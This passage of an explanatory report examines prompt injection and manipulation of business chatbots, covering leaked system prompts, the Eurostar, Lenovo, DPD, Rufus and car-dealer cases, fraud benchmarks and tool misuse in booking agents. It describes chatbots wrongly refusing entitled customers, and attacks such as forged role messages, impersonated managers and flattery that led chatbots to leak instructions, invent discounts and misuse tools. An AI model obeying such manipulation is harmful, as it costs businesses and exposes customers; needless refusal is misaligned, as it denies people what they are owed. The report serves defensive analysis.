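Strict wording in the system prompt helped much less once the attacker could forge a role. It considerably reduced successful attempts to make the chatbot write code, especially when it explicitly forbade coding, but it did nothing to stop forged system messages from extracting the prompt. A business that relies on its system prompt also relies on its plugin to label messages correctly, and few owners would think to ask whether it does.

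Larger models were not always safer. GPT-4.1 revealed its instructions in response to every forged system message, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini never did. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt at both tasks, including those with forged assistant messages.

The low numbers for ordinary messages may understate the risk. Kaya and colleagues wanted to compare plugins and settings, so they used fairly simple attacks and did not revise them after each failure. OpenAI's paid testers, who could keep trying, broke even a specially trained model on more than a tenth of their tasks. Models newer than these 11 should do better against ordinary hostile messages, but there is less reason to expect improvement against forged system messages.

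### What a leaked system prompt is worth

The leaked prompts support the objection that these leaks matter little because system prompts are rarely interesting. Almost a third were exact copies of a template that an attacker could have read in the plugin maker's documentation. Most of the others added a name for the chatbot, a tone of voice, or the organisation's address and contact details. Four of the 17 plugins displayed the owner's prompt in plain text, so anyone who knew where to look could read it without attacking the model.

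Similarly, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the security foundation OWASP, advises businesses not to treat the system prompt as a secret and notes that an attacker can work out most of its rules by watching how the chatbot responds. A leak is dangerous when the prompt contains sensitive information, such as a password for the order system. OWASP also gives the example of a bank whose prompt states a daily transaction limit. Learning the limit helps an attacker only if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce it, which is a weakness even without a leak.

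Kaya and colleagues worry more about leaked prompts, because someone who has read a chatbot's instructions can design a better attack against them. This is true, but it mostly just saves the attacker time. A shop that keeps passwords out of its prompt and enforces its limits elsewhere would probably lose little if the prompt were made public.

The same study found more worrying leaks. Some live chatbots gave out email addresses and details of past customer service conversations, apparently because the owners had included this material when they customised the chatbot. The plugins have no built-in way to filter out such details. Another plugin, active on more than 130 sites, connected to OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the owner's access key. A stranger can use that key to run up charges on the owner's account without talking to the chatbot. The plugin's maker has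 only partly fixed this.

### Eurostar

Larger companies can make the same mistake with the conversation history. In 2025, Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners examined the chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his report at length. The chatbot answered free-text questions, and the browser sent the whole conversation back to Eurostar's server with each question. A filter checked new messages and signed the ones that passed.

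Eurostar's chatbot used message signatures, which would have protected the small-business plugins, but its server verified only the signature on the latest message. A visitor could change an earlier message and send a harmless one last, and the server would pass the altered text to the model unchecked. Donald used this flaw to get past the filter, then got the model to reveal its name and system prompt.

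Donald found two other flaws. Eurostar had instructed the model to write its replies in HTML, the language of web pages, so that it could include links to help articles. The site inserted these replies directly into the chat window, so if a visitor got the model to write other HTML, the browser treated that as part of the page too. He tested this only with harmless examples. The server also accepted made-up conversation identifiers because it did not check them.

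The model played a small part in this. It followed text it should have treated as untrusted, and it disclosed its instructions. The unchecked history, raw HTML and loose identifiers are ordinary web software faults that replacing the model would not have fixed. Donald described the fixes as "not exotic".

Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot was an experimental service with no access to other systems, and that all customer data sat behind a login. Donald agreed that his injection had not exposed other customers' data, so City AM's headline, *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, goes further than the evidence. Eurostar has fixed the flaws, but it handled the report badly. Pen Test Partners wrote on 11 June and again a week later but got no answer. When a colleague of Donald's eventually reached the head of security through LinkedIn, the company suggested that the researchers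 were attempting blackmail.

A developer known as mldangelo, who works on the LLM testing tool Promptfoo, argues that most of this was not a vulnerability. Donald did not read anyone else's chat, change a booking or take over an account. Getting past the filter on a chatbot with no tools lets you send the model different text, which you can do with any LLM. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts of their own. The HTML code ran only in the browser of the person who had asked for it. Security people call this self-XSS, after cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser as if it came from the website. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, treats self-XSS as ineligible unless it affects other accounts.

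This seems like a fair assessment of what Donald demonstrated. He also conceded that the problems were not desperately serious, and his main concern was a later version of the chatbot that handles bookings or loyalty accounts. The two disagree over how much weight to give that later version. Companies tend to add functions to a chatbot that works, and an unchecked history is easier to fix before it gives access to customer records. But the developer also lists what would have turned the HTML flaw into a real attack, and one item is a chat transcript that opens on a support agent's screen, which researchers had demonstrated at another company four months earlier.

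### Lenovo

In August 2025, researchers at the news site Cybernews published an attack on Lena, the computer maker Lenovo's customer service chatbot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. AI Incident Database's *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) contains their full report. The attack used a single 400-character message, which began with an ordinary question about a laptop and then asked for the answer in a format that made the reply contain code as well as product details.

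Lenovo's system stored this reply in the conversation history without removing the code. When the attacker asked for a human, a support agent opened the conversation, and the code ran in the agent's browser. It could then send the attacker the agent's session cookie, the data a website uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. With that cookie, the attacker could enter the support system as the agent without a password, and might then read other customers' chats.

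The researchers demonstrated the theft of a session cookie through Lenovo's chatbot, a serious flaw in itself. They thought an attacker might also be able to run commands on Lenovo's machines and move deeper into its network, but they did not try it. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot* mentions this possibility in its opening sentence.

Lenovo acknowledged the flaw and said it had "implemented corrective actions". It thanked the researchers for reporting it in a way that let the company deploy a fix without putting customers at risk.

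The model's flaw was that it followed a stranger's request to format its reply in HTML. This would be fine for a general assistant, since people often ask for HTML, but a support chatbot has little reason to write it, and a stricter system prompt might have made it refuse. The web flaw was that Lenovo's system treated the model's reply as safe to display. If the system had shown the code as plain text, the support agent would have seen some odd symbols and nothing would have run.

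Web developers have known about cross-site scripting for decades, and most know not to trust what a visitor types. A chatbot makes it easier to trust dangerous text by mistake, because the text comes from the company's own software. The developer may clean the customer's message but forget that the chatbot's reply can contain whatever the customer asked for. According to Cybernews, Lenovo checked neither adequately. Willing mentions a similar flaw in a chatbot from the supplier Yellow.ai, where researchers got the model to produce code that could have let them take over accounts. Yellow.ai has since patched the flaw.

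Lenovo's case also suggests that a chatbot can be vulnerable even if it has no tools. The attacker didn't need Lena to look up an order or change a record, because the access belonged to the human agent who opened the chat. Handing a conversation to a person is one of the most common things a customer service chatbot does.

### DPD and the rude poem

The best-known embarrassment involved hardly any trickery and no web flaw. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in Britain, was using the delivery company DPD's chatbot to look for a missing parcel. According to BusinessLIVE (2024), when the chatbot could not help, he asked it for a joke, then for a poem about the failings of automated customer service, and then encouraged it to swear, and it did all three. Fortune (2024) reports that it also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. His post about the exchange had nearly two million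 views by the time Digital Trends covered it.

DPD said it had used AI in its chat successfully for years and that an error had occurred after a system update the day before. It switched the AI off immediately. If the explanation is right, the update removed limits on the chatbot, and nobody tested for them before customers used the new version. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) attributes the incident to inadequate oversight.

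This was direct injection and hardly a jailbreak, since a poem that insults a delivery company breaks no general rule.

The incident did real harm, though much less than a stolen login would. DPD had to withdraw a service that other people were using for ordinary questions, and a very large audience saw it happen. The poem itself misled nobody. Beauchamp knew that he had asked for it, and critics of the company enjoyed it. No figures show that DPD lost customers, and the damage was probably brief.

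The poem also spread because it described a real failure. Beauchamp's first complaint was that the chatbot was useless at answering queries, and he told a television interviewer that he still had no parcel. A filter for swear words and criticism would have spared DPD the publicity, but Beauchamp would still have had neither his parcel nor an answer.

This kind of exchange embarrasses a business only if someone publishes it, usually as a screenshot. DPD confirmed what had happened, but in 2026 two restaurant chains faced viral screenshots of exchanges that probably never took place.

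### Free computing: McDonald's, Chipotle and Amazon

In March 2026, a widely shared post appeared to show Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer service chatbot, writing software for a customer. A month later, many posts made the same claim about McDonald's assistant, and one advised readers to stop paying for a Claude subscription and use it instead. Fast Company reports that the McDonald's story drew about 1.6 million views.

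Both stories are probably false. A Chipotle spokeswoman said that someone had Photoshopped the post, and that Pepper does not use generative AI and cannot write code. The denial about McDonald's is weaker because it comes from an unnamed source familiar with the matter, who said that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the company believed the screenshots and videos were fraudulent. The Instagram posts that Fast Company saw all used the same image as proof, which suggests a hoax, since a working trick should have produced many different images.

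The evidence about Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus is better but also patchy. Dror and Lanyado (2024), in *Bad Rufus*, followed up a July 2024 post reporting that it would answer almost anything. They work for Lasso Security, which sells protection for LLMs. They found that Rufus answered questions far outside shopping without any special technique, including one about how to make a petrol bomb. It refused to say where to buy acid, but when they asked for a T-shirt and acid together, it refused to help with the T-shirt and listed shops that sell acid. A few simple questions also got it to disclose its system prompt.

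In another test, Rufus declined to recommend products for a robbery but listed suitable ones under the refusal. Dror and Lanyado blame the way Amazon combined retrieval with its safety filters. It seems likely that one part of the system wrote the reply while another picked the products, and that the refusal applied only to the first.

By March 2026, the evidence was less clear. A user posted what looked like a correct answer from Rufus to a technical question about robotics. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes the outlet's own attempts. Rufus compared two families of computer processor on the first try, but a reader reasonably objected that comparing products is a shopping assistant's job. Rufus also began to answer a question about whether the AI bubble would burst, then stopped partway, and the outlet's other attempts failed. These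 results only weakly support the claim that Rufus can be "easily" jailbroken.

Fast Company also reports that Reddit users claim to have reached the model behind Rufus by getting past a simple keyword filter. One Reddit post, however, called Rufus extremely hard to break and not worth the trouble. Most people online say the model is Anthropic's Claude, while others say it is Amazon's Nova. Fast Company dates the acid and T-shirt test to between late 2025 and early 2026, but Dror and Lanyado published it in July 2024, so it is not evidence that Rufus was still as vulnerable two years later. None of these tests covers Alexa for Shopping, which replaced Rufus.

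Rufus answered questions that had nothing to do with shopping, freely in 2024 and less reliably in 2026. Nobody has shown that it could replace a paid subscription, or how much the misuse cost Amazon. Dror and Lanyado warn of "hefty processing costs" without giving a figure. One person asking a shopping assistant for homework help costs the company very little, and most people would find a free general assistant easier to use.

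The economics change if someone automates the requests. Criminals already break into companies' cloud accounts and resell access to the LLMs there, and Kaya and colleagues think the same could happen with public chatbots. They give no example of this happening to a shop, but they report that the maker of the most popular plugin added an explicit ban on coding to its standard prompts, probably because its users had complained of real abuse.

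A small shop would also feel the loss much sooner than Amazon. Some chatbots in the plugin study had stopped working because their owners' OpenAI quotas had run out. Ordinary customers may have used them up, or the owners may have stopped paying. But a stranger could also use up a quota by asking programming questions, leaving the shop's customers without a chatbot until the owner noticed and bought more.

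## Discounts, refunds and promises the business did not authorise

A chatbot can cost a business money through a statement, a promise or a transaction. If the shoe shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can return sale boots when the policy doesn't allow it, it has made a false statement, which matters only if she acts on it. If it offers her £30 off her next pair, it has made a promise, which the shop can still honour or refuse. If it calls the refund tool and £30 goes to her card, it has made a transaction, and the shop has to ask for its money back.

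A chatbot with no tools can still write that it has just issued a refund, so its wording is a poor guide to whether it has taken an action or only made a promise. How much a promise alone costs the business depends on the law.

### Where bargaining ends

Customers are free to ask for a lower price. Suppose a shop lets its chatbot take up to 10% off to close a sale. A customer who gets 10% off by mentioning a cheaper rival is bargaining. If the rival doesn't exist, the customer has lied, but the chatbot has still done only what the shop allowed. It becomes prompt injection when the customer lies about the discount limit itself.

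This test is harder to apply when the shop never meant its chatbot to give discounts. Any discount then counts as prompt injection, however politely the customer asked. But customers can't see the system prompt, and some will believe that the chatbot can haggle. Because the business's intent determines what counts as an injection, a customer can carry one out without realising it, and their guilt depends on what they knew.

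### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, Chris White, a musician and software engineer, noticed that the chat window of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a Californian car dealer, ran on ChatGPT. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that he got it to write a computer program and posted screenshots, which drew other people to the chatbot. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a new Chevy Tahoe, a large SUV, for a dollar. According to The Decoder, he had asked it to agree with customers and supplied the words that declared the offer binding. This was prompt injection, because Bakke did not haggle over the price but replaced the dealer's rules with his own, and the model accepted those rules from a customer.

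Another visitor, Colin Fraser, posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what to offer. He got the price of a used Chevrolet reduced from $18,633 to $17,300, about 7%, with a weekend at a resort included. The small discount resembles the result of ordinary haggling, but Fraser got it by impersonating a manager. Nothing checked who was giving the orders, even though a manager would not normally give them through a public chat window.

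Neither man seems to have got a car, and Business Insider notes that the one-dollar deal was not legally binding. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot to several hundred dealers, shut it down on this dealer's site. Fullpath's chief executive said that people kept trying for hours but most attempts failed. Business Insider's reporter saw logs in which the chatbot often refused.

### The 80% discount

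The British case rests on one anonymous post to a legal advice forum on Reddit in February 2026. The writer owned an online shop and used a chatbot to answer questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. It had worked well for more than six months before one customer talked to it for an hour. According to dev.ua's retelling, *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, the customer got it to demonstrate percentage calculations, moved on to discounts on a theoretical order and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off, then raised the discount to 80%.

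The code failed at the checkout. According to Hinojosa's article on the legal questions, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, the customer then paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to sue, and the owner returned the deposit.

This exchange counts as injection because the owner never wanted the chatbot to set prices, even though nothing in this account suggests that the customer claimed false authority or told the chatbot to ignore its instructions. Someone who asked once and got 25% off might fairly call it bargaining, but it is harder to defend spending an hour flattering the chatbot about an imaginary order and then placing a real one. The shop was lucky that its checkout accepted only real codes, so the promised discount could not be applied.

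### The buy-back offer

BMW Toronto's chatbot offered to buy back a customer's car without any attack on the system. Zack Giacomelli had bought a used BMW X3 from the dealer, and when it developed serious problems he asked whether the dealer would buy it back. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* describes the text he received from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", a chatbot that appeared to be a salesperson, offering C$27,162.79, exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his loan.

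The chatbot, Quinn, had confused the loan balance with the value of the car. An employee noticed and withdrew the offer. After the broadcaster CBC made contact, the dealer agreed to pay after all, reportedly about C$7,000 more than the car was worth, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026).

Giacomelli did bargain, but in good faith and with what looked like a member of staff. A reader commenting on The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* thought the dealer should have paid the C$28,000 Giacomelli asked for next, since Quinn had replied that it "sounds reasonable". A person who had to approve each offer would probably have caught the error. Of the three businesses, the dealership is the only one that reportedly lost money on the deal itself.

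### Zhang's hundred messages

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) tested how often such attempts work by writing 100 hostile messages for ten customer service settings and sending them to five models. Each model had a short system prompt and no tools, and Zhang kept only its first reply to each message. Two of the five, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it went along with the request. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

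Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support and 28% at a hotel front desk. The rate was 13% to 17% for a bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline, and 2% to 6% for a housing chatbot, a healthcare portal and a second-hand marketplace.

The models differed too. The rates below come from a regression that adjusts for the setting and for which model did the scoring.

| Model | Adjusted success rate | 95% confidence interval |
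|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against the older GPT-4o, so a business can't assume that upgrading the model will make its chatbot harder to manipulate. The most effective technique, which succeeded about 26% of the time, was to split a request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. Directly ordering the model to forget its rules was the least effective, at about 10%.

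All of these rates measure promises, because no reply could move money. A score of 4 includes replies in which the chatbot agrees to a request but says it lacks the access to carry it out. The system prompts also instruct the models to follow company policy but don't include the policy, and the airline chatbot had no way to look up whether a fare was refundable.

The comparison between settings is weaker still, because each setting has only about ten messages and the instructions differ. The online store's prompt forbids the chatbot to create discounts, while the airline's has no such rule. In healthcare, nearly all the messages seek medical records instead of money. The low rate there suggests that models are careful with patients' records, but it is little evidence of whether a clinic's chatbot would waive a bill. Zhang advises against treating the results as a ranking of real-world risk.

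### Agents that have a policy to keep

A more realistic test gives the model a written policy, a customer database and tools that can change the database. The best-known is tau-bench, in which one LLM plays a customer with a goal and another plays the service agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which builds on tau-bench, describes retail tasks such as managing orders and returns. A program checks what the agent did against the correct result. In tau-bench's successor, tau2-bench, the customer can also use tools.

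These agents fail some tasks even when the customer is polite. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training an open model, four models completed between 73.7% and 84.6% of tau2-bench's retail tasks with the same simulated customer. Scores depend heavily on which LLM plays the customer. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% with one LLM and 80.7% with a newer one. Some failures may also be due to flawed test tasks, since later audits found errors in those of the original tau-bench.

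These scores measure helpfulness, which *FraudBench* (2026), a test of banking agents against fraudsters, distinguishes from resistance to fraud. The customers in tau-bench do not plan to cheat, but Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) gave the customer a plan to do so in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. One LLM picked out the relevant rules, others planned a false story and listed the facts to leave out, and the last talked to the agent. For example, the customer might claim to have bought insurance in order to cancel a ticket that the airline does not allow customers to cancel. The attack works if the agent believes this without checking the booking.

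On 20 airline tasks, GPT-4o broke the policy 42.5% of the time when the customer just asked and 70.0% of the time when the customer followed a plan. On 30 retail tasks that required the agent to verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive, GPT-4o failed 6.7% of the time and Qwen2.5-70B failed up to 46.7% of the time. These models are now old, and the attackers had read the policy, which real customers usually can't read in full.

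*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against simulated customers who had not seen the policy. The simulated shop has 33 tools and 17 kinds of scam, such as getting a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. In the plain version, the customer is given a goal but no set strategy. In the tailored version, the customer is given a story and a series of tactics to try as the agent resists. In the last version, the customer first makes an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation.

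| Model | Plain attempt | Tailored story | Tailored story after an honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.8% | 28.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.3% | 33.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.2% | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.8% | 47.1% | 63.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.9% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

Not every failure counted in the table is a payout. After trying these tactics, the customer often asks for something the policy allows, and an agent that has become too suspicious to provide it also fails. Every model did worse after completing a legitimate task for the customer, even though that task gave the customer no right to the next request. Sending two of the models the full policy again just before the attack made no real difference. Two add-on systems that check the agent's actions lowered the average failure rate for tailored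 stories from 39% to about 30%.

An agent that refuses every claim would never pay a fraudster, but it would also deny honest customers money they are owed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a test for wrongful refusals. The test has 112 cases, from shop refunds to health-insurance claims, and in 64 of them the customer is entitled to what they ask for. A shop that makes its chatbot stricter after an embarrassing payout needs to test for both wrongful payouts and wrongful refusals.

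### A worked example of the losses

A business can estimate its monthly loss by multiplying the number of chats it handles each month (N), the share of customers who try to cheat (a), their success rate (s) and the average loss per success (L).

Expected loss = N × a × s × L

These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. A shop handles 20,000 chats a month, each from a different customer, and 100 of those customers (0.5%) try to cheat. If 15% of them succeed, the shop makes 15 wrongful refunds. If 12 are for £40, two are for £150 and one is for £1,000, the total is £1,780, or about 9p per chat.

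Now the shop caps what its chatbot can refund at £50 per customer per month. The 12 small refunds still go through, but the other three shrink to £50 each, and the total falls to £630. The cap saves money because a few large refunds made up most of the loss, but it doesn't change the success rate.

Repeated attempts change the result more than the cap does. If each cheat makes five attempts, each with an independent 15% chance of success, about 56% of cheats (1 − 0.85⁵) succeed at least once.

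| | No cap | £50 cap per customer |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | £1,780 | £630 |
| Up to five attempts, stopping after a success | about £6,600 | about £2,340 |

The second row is probably too high, because a trick that fails once against a model is likely to fail again. In the airline test by Nakash and colleagues, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded at least once in 79.2% of pairs of attempts. Independent attempts with a 70% success rate each would have given 91%. The cap also has to apply per customer rather than per refund, or a persistent cheat could collect £50 several times.

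A shop might reasonably accept a loss of 9p per chat, but a single discount like the British customer's would be much harder to accept. If £8,000 was the full price of that order, 80% off comes to £6,400, more than three months of the uncapped losses in the first row.

### Who bears the loss

The example assumes that the business pays every time. It usually does once a refund has been completed, unless it can recover the money. If the chatbot only made a statement or promise, whether the business must pay depends on the law. The best-known ruling on this comes from a small claims case in British Columbia.

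Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the application.

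In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the chatbot's misleading answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another.

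He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. In money terms, Moffatt got roughly what the chatbot had said to expect.

Lawyers should be careful about how heavily they rely on this ruling. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024), a note to fellow legal scholars, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so a better-prepared company might have had a defence. The ruling doesn't establish whether the chatbot used an LLM, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that.

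Hinojosa would use the doctrine of apparent authority to hold businesses to their chatbots' promises. An agent has apparent authority when the employer's conduct leads a reasonable customer to believe that the agent may act, even if the employer has not allowed it. A shop that puts its name on a chat window and calls it customer service arguably creates that belief. Apparent authority could make the promise itself binding, whereas misrepresentation compensates the customer for relying on something false. Hinojosa argues that the business chose the chatbot and can monitor it, while the customer can't tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. For the same reason, she would not let a standard disclaimer remove the liability.

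Even on this view, the belief must be reasonable and come from something the business did. Fraser invented the manager himself, so he could hardly claim that the dealer had led him to believe the manager existed.

In common-law countries, a buyer also generally can't hold a seller to an offer that the buyer knew, or plainly should have known, was a mistake. That rule clearly covers a new SUV for a dollar. The 80% discount is less clear because shops do sometimes sell goods that cheaply, but the customer had spent an hour producing the offer and had watched the checkout reject the code before paying the deposit. Giacomelli would have had a much better argument, because the offer he received was too high but not absurdly so, and it appeared to come from a salesperson who knew the trade. No court ruled on any of these three cases.

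Consumer regulators have focused on cases where a business misleads its customers. In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another company supplies it. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) uses refunds as an example. The agent must apply the customer's legal rights as well as the shop's own terms, and someone with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges. Companies that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA also wants businesses to tell customers they are talking to an AI if this might affect their decisions, which Quinn's texts apparently did not do.

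Australia's regulator took a similar position in 2025, warning that misleading AI answers could lead to enforcement action and penalties. Inside Retail notes that a chatbot's answers can break the law either by denying a customer a remedy or by promising too much. None of this gives customers who trick a chatbot a right to what they obtain, and the CMA's guidance doesn't discuss such customers.

Moffatt and Bakke could both produce a screenshot of a company's chatbot making a commitment. Moffatt had asked an honest question and spent money because of the answer, whereas Bakke had supplied the answer himself and could not have relied on it, because he knew the dealer had never agreed to it. Only the rest of the conversation shows this difference, so a business that wants to prove manipulation needs a trustworthy copy of the whole exchange. Fullpath had logs, but a shop whose plugin stores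 the history in the visitor's browser, where the visitor can rewrite it, may have only the customer's word for what was said.

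## Appointments and account changes: when the chatbot can act

When a chatbot can only write replies, somebody usually has to believe or honour its text before an attack does any harm. Tools remove this delay because software carries out the model's requests. If an attack makes the model request a cancellation, the software cancels the appointment and frees the slot before anyone at the clinic has read the conversation.

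The software needs permission to change appointments, so a clinic may give its booking tool its own account on the scheduling system. Because the chatbot serves every patient, that account can read and change every patient's appointments, even though the person typing may have no right to see any of them.

A chatbot that can change appointments and accounts can become a confused deputy, a program persuaded to use its permissions for someone who lacks them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept statistics about its use. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user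 had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate its own permissions from the user's.

A file name was enough to misdirect Hardy's compiler, but an LLM may also respond to flattery, a false emergency or an invented manager. The best remedy is still to make the tool act with the customer's permissions instead of the chatbot's. If the booking tool can reach only the records of the patient who has logged in, a misled model can at worst muddle that patient's appointments. But this doesn't help with people who telephone, new patients or anyone who has forgotten a password, and a business particularly wants its chatbot to help them.

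### Who is asking, what they may do, and what the model decided

Older software usually verified users' identity at login and checked their permissions before letting them act. In a chat, a single message can combine a claimed identity, a claimed permission and an instruction. For example, someone can write that she is Maria's daughter and that Maria wants her scan moved to Friday. She has proved neither her identity nor her permission to make the change, but the model may still respond with a well-formed tool call to reschedule the scan.

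Security staff call the identity check authentication and the permission check authorisation. The model's decision can't replace either check, so the software should treat a tool call as a proposal and run both checks before acting on it. Message roles don't help much, because the "user" label shows only that a message came from the chat window, not who typed it or whose records that person may see. A model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly could still reschedule another person's scan, because the clinic wants its chatbot to reschedule scans for patients.

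Proving who you are doesn't establish what you are allowed to do, especially in healthcare. ReferralMD (2026), which sells a telephone agent for booking appointments, says patients, guardians and providers can all call it. A mother can prove her identity and still have no right to see her adult son's appointments, while a receptionist at another practice may be entitled to book for a patient she has never met.

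AI agents may soon book appointments on patients' behalf. Bruce (2026), in *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, reports the view of Nabile Safdar, the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, that health systems will have to either block these agents or build their own. A patient's agent could give her date of birth and insurance number and answer every security question correctly, but so could someone who had stolen her details. The clinic would still need to know that she had authorised the agent to make the booking.

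### The tools on 144 live chatbots

Kaya and colleagues looked at which tools businesses switch on. The most popular plugin in their study introduced tools in February 2025. By April, 144 chatbots had at least one tool active, on about 2% of the sites that used the plugin. Of these chatbots, 43 had web search, 40 had the appointment service Calendly, and 10 could notify staff through Slack, a workplace messaging program. Forty-two had custom tools that the site's own developers defined, for example to track orders or pass a conversation to a person.

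The researchers could count the tools without talking to the chatbots because the plugin leaked a list of them in the chat window's code. The plugin's network traffic also exposed each tool call and the raw result, before the model had processed it. If an order tool returned a customer's whole record, including their address, and the model mentioned only the delivery date, a visitor could find the rest in the traffic. Telling the model to keep the address private would not help, because the server would already have sent it.

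The custom tools are probably the most dangerous, because the leaked information suggested that some could reach databases, recover passwords or generate emails. Kaya and colleagues did not test these tools because testing them on live sites would have been too invasive. They also left out Calendly, which only gives out public calendar links and so offers an attacker very little.

The researchers tested the Slack tool instead, on their simulated water-bottle shop. The chatbot had instructions to notify one staff channel whenever a customer mentioned the brand or a purchase. The attack was designed to make it post a malicious link in a different channel that the whole organisation could see. Staff might trust such a link because it came from their own company's system. The table gives the success rates for attacks sent as ordinary customer messages, without forged labels. The researchers ran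 the attack ten times on each model under each system prompt.

| Maker of the model | Loose system prompt | Strict | Strict, with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5 models) | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Anthropic (3 models) | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| Google (3 models) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 20% to 100% depending on the maker, which overstates the rate for OpenAI. Anthropic's average is also misleading, because nearly all of it comes from one small model, Claude Haiku 3.5, which misused the tool every time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 misused it in 2 of 30 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

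The two strict system prompts stopped almost every ordinary attempt to extract the instructions or get a computer program, but under the same prompts the models misused the notification tool in 83 of 220 attempts. This is probably because the strict prompts forbid tasks outside the chatbot's role, and sending notifications is part of that role. The attacker only had to change where the notification went and what it contained.

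Attacks succeeded more often with forged messages. With a forged "assistant" message, the average success rate across all 11 models was 48% under the loose prompt and 71% under the prompt with the coding ban. Every forged message worked on Sonnet 4, although no ordinary message had. It isn't clear why success rose as the prompts became stricter, and some of the difference may be chance, since each setting was tested with ten attempts.

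Newer models may do better, but the tool also had a design fault that doesn't depend on the model. It let the model choose the channel and write the topic, although the shop wanted only one channel and two topics. If code had set the channel and rejected any other topic, a misled model could at worst have sent an unnecessary notification to that channel.

### Booking agents in clinics

Several health services already use agents that can do more than send a Slack notification. ReferralMD's agent, launched in August 2026, makes and receives phone calls. It verifies the patient's identity, asks the reason for the visit, offers times from the live calendar, and writes the booking into the clinic's system without staff involvement. Assort Health (2026) sells agents that call patients, and says more than 1,000 providers use them. The company says its agents rescheduled 53% of the appointments when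 a snowstorm closed the Boston Bone & Joint Institute.

Catholic Health, a hospital group on Long Island, first used voice agents to help patients reset passwords and recover usernames for MyChart, the portal where they can read test results and messages. Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating patient hold times* describes the project, summarizing a conference session that the group gave with its supplier Notable. The help desk received about 5,000 calls a month, costing $10 each. The agents now handle 64% of calls without passing them to a person. Catholic Health has since begun using voice agents on its patient access lines, initially for identity checks, triage and routing. Those lines receive about 600,000 calls a year.

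The best evidence of safety is a study by RadiantGraph, which makes voice agents, and Oshi Health, an online clinic for digestive problems. RadiantGraph's *Study Finds AI Voice Agents Increased Specialty Care Program Enrollment Rates 340%* (2026) reports that the agents contacted nearly 8,800 members over seven weeks in late 2025 and that the researchers identified no safety incidents. This is a good sign for ordinary use, but the clinic was calling its own members to encourage them to book, and the study measured how many completed appointments. It did not test the agents against people trying to deceive them.

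None of these accounts describes an attack on a booking agent, though companies rarely disclose security breaches. The risks in the following example are therefore inferred from how such agents work, not from a known attack on a clinic.

### A clinic booking, step by step

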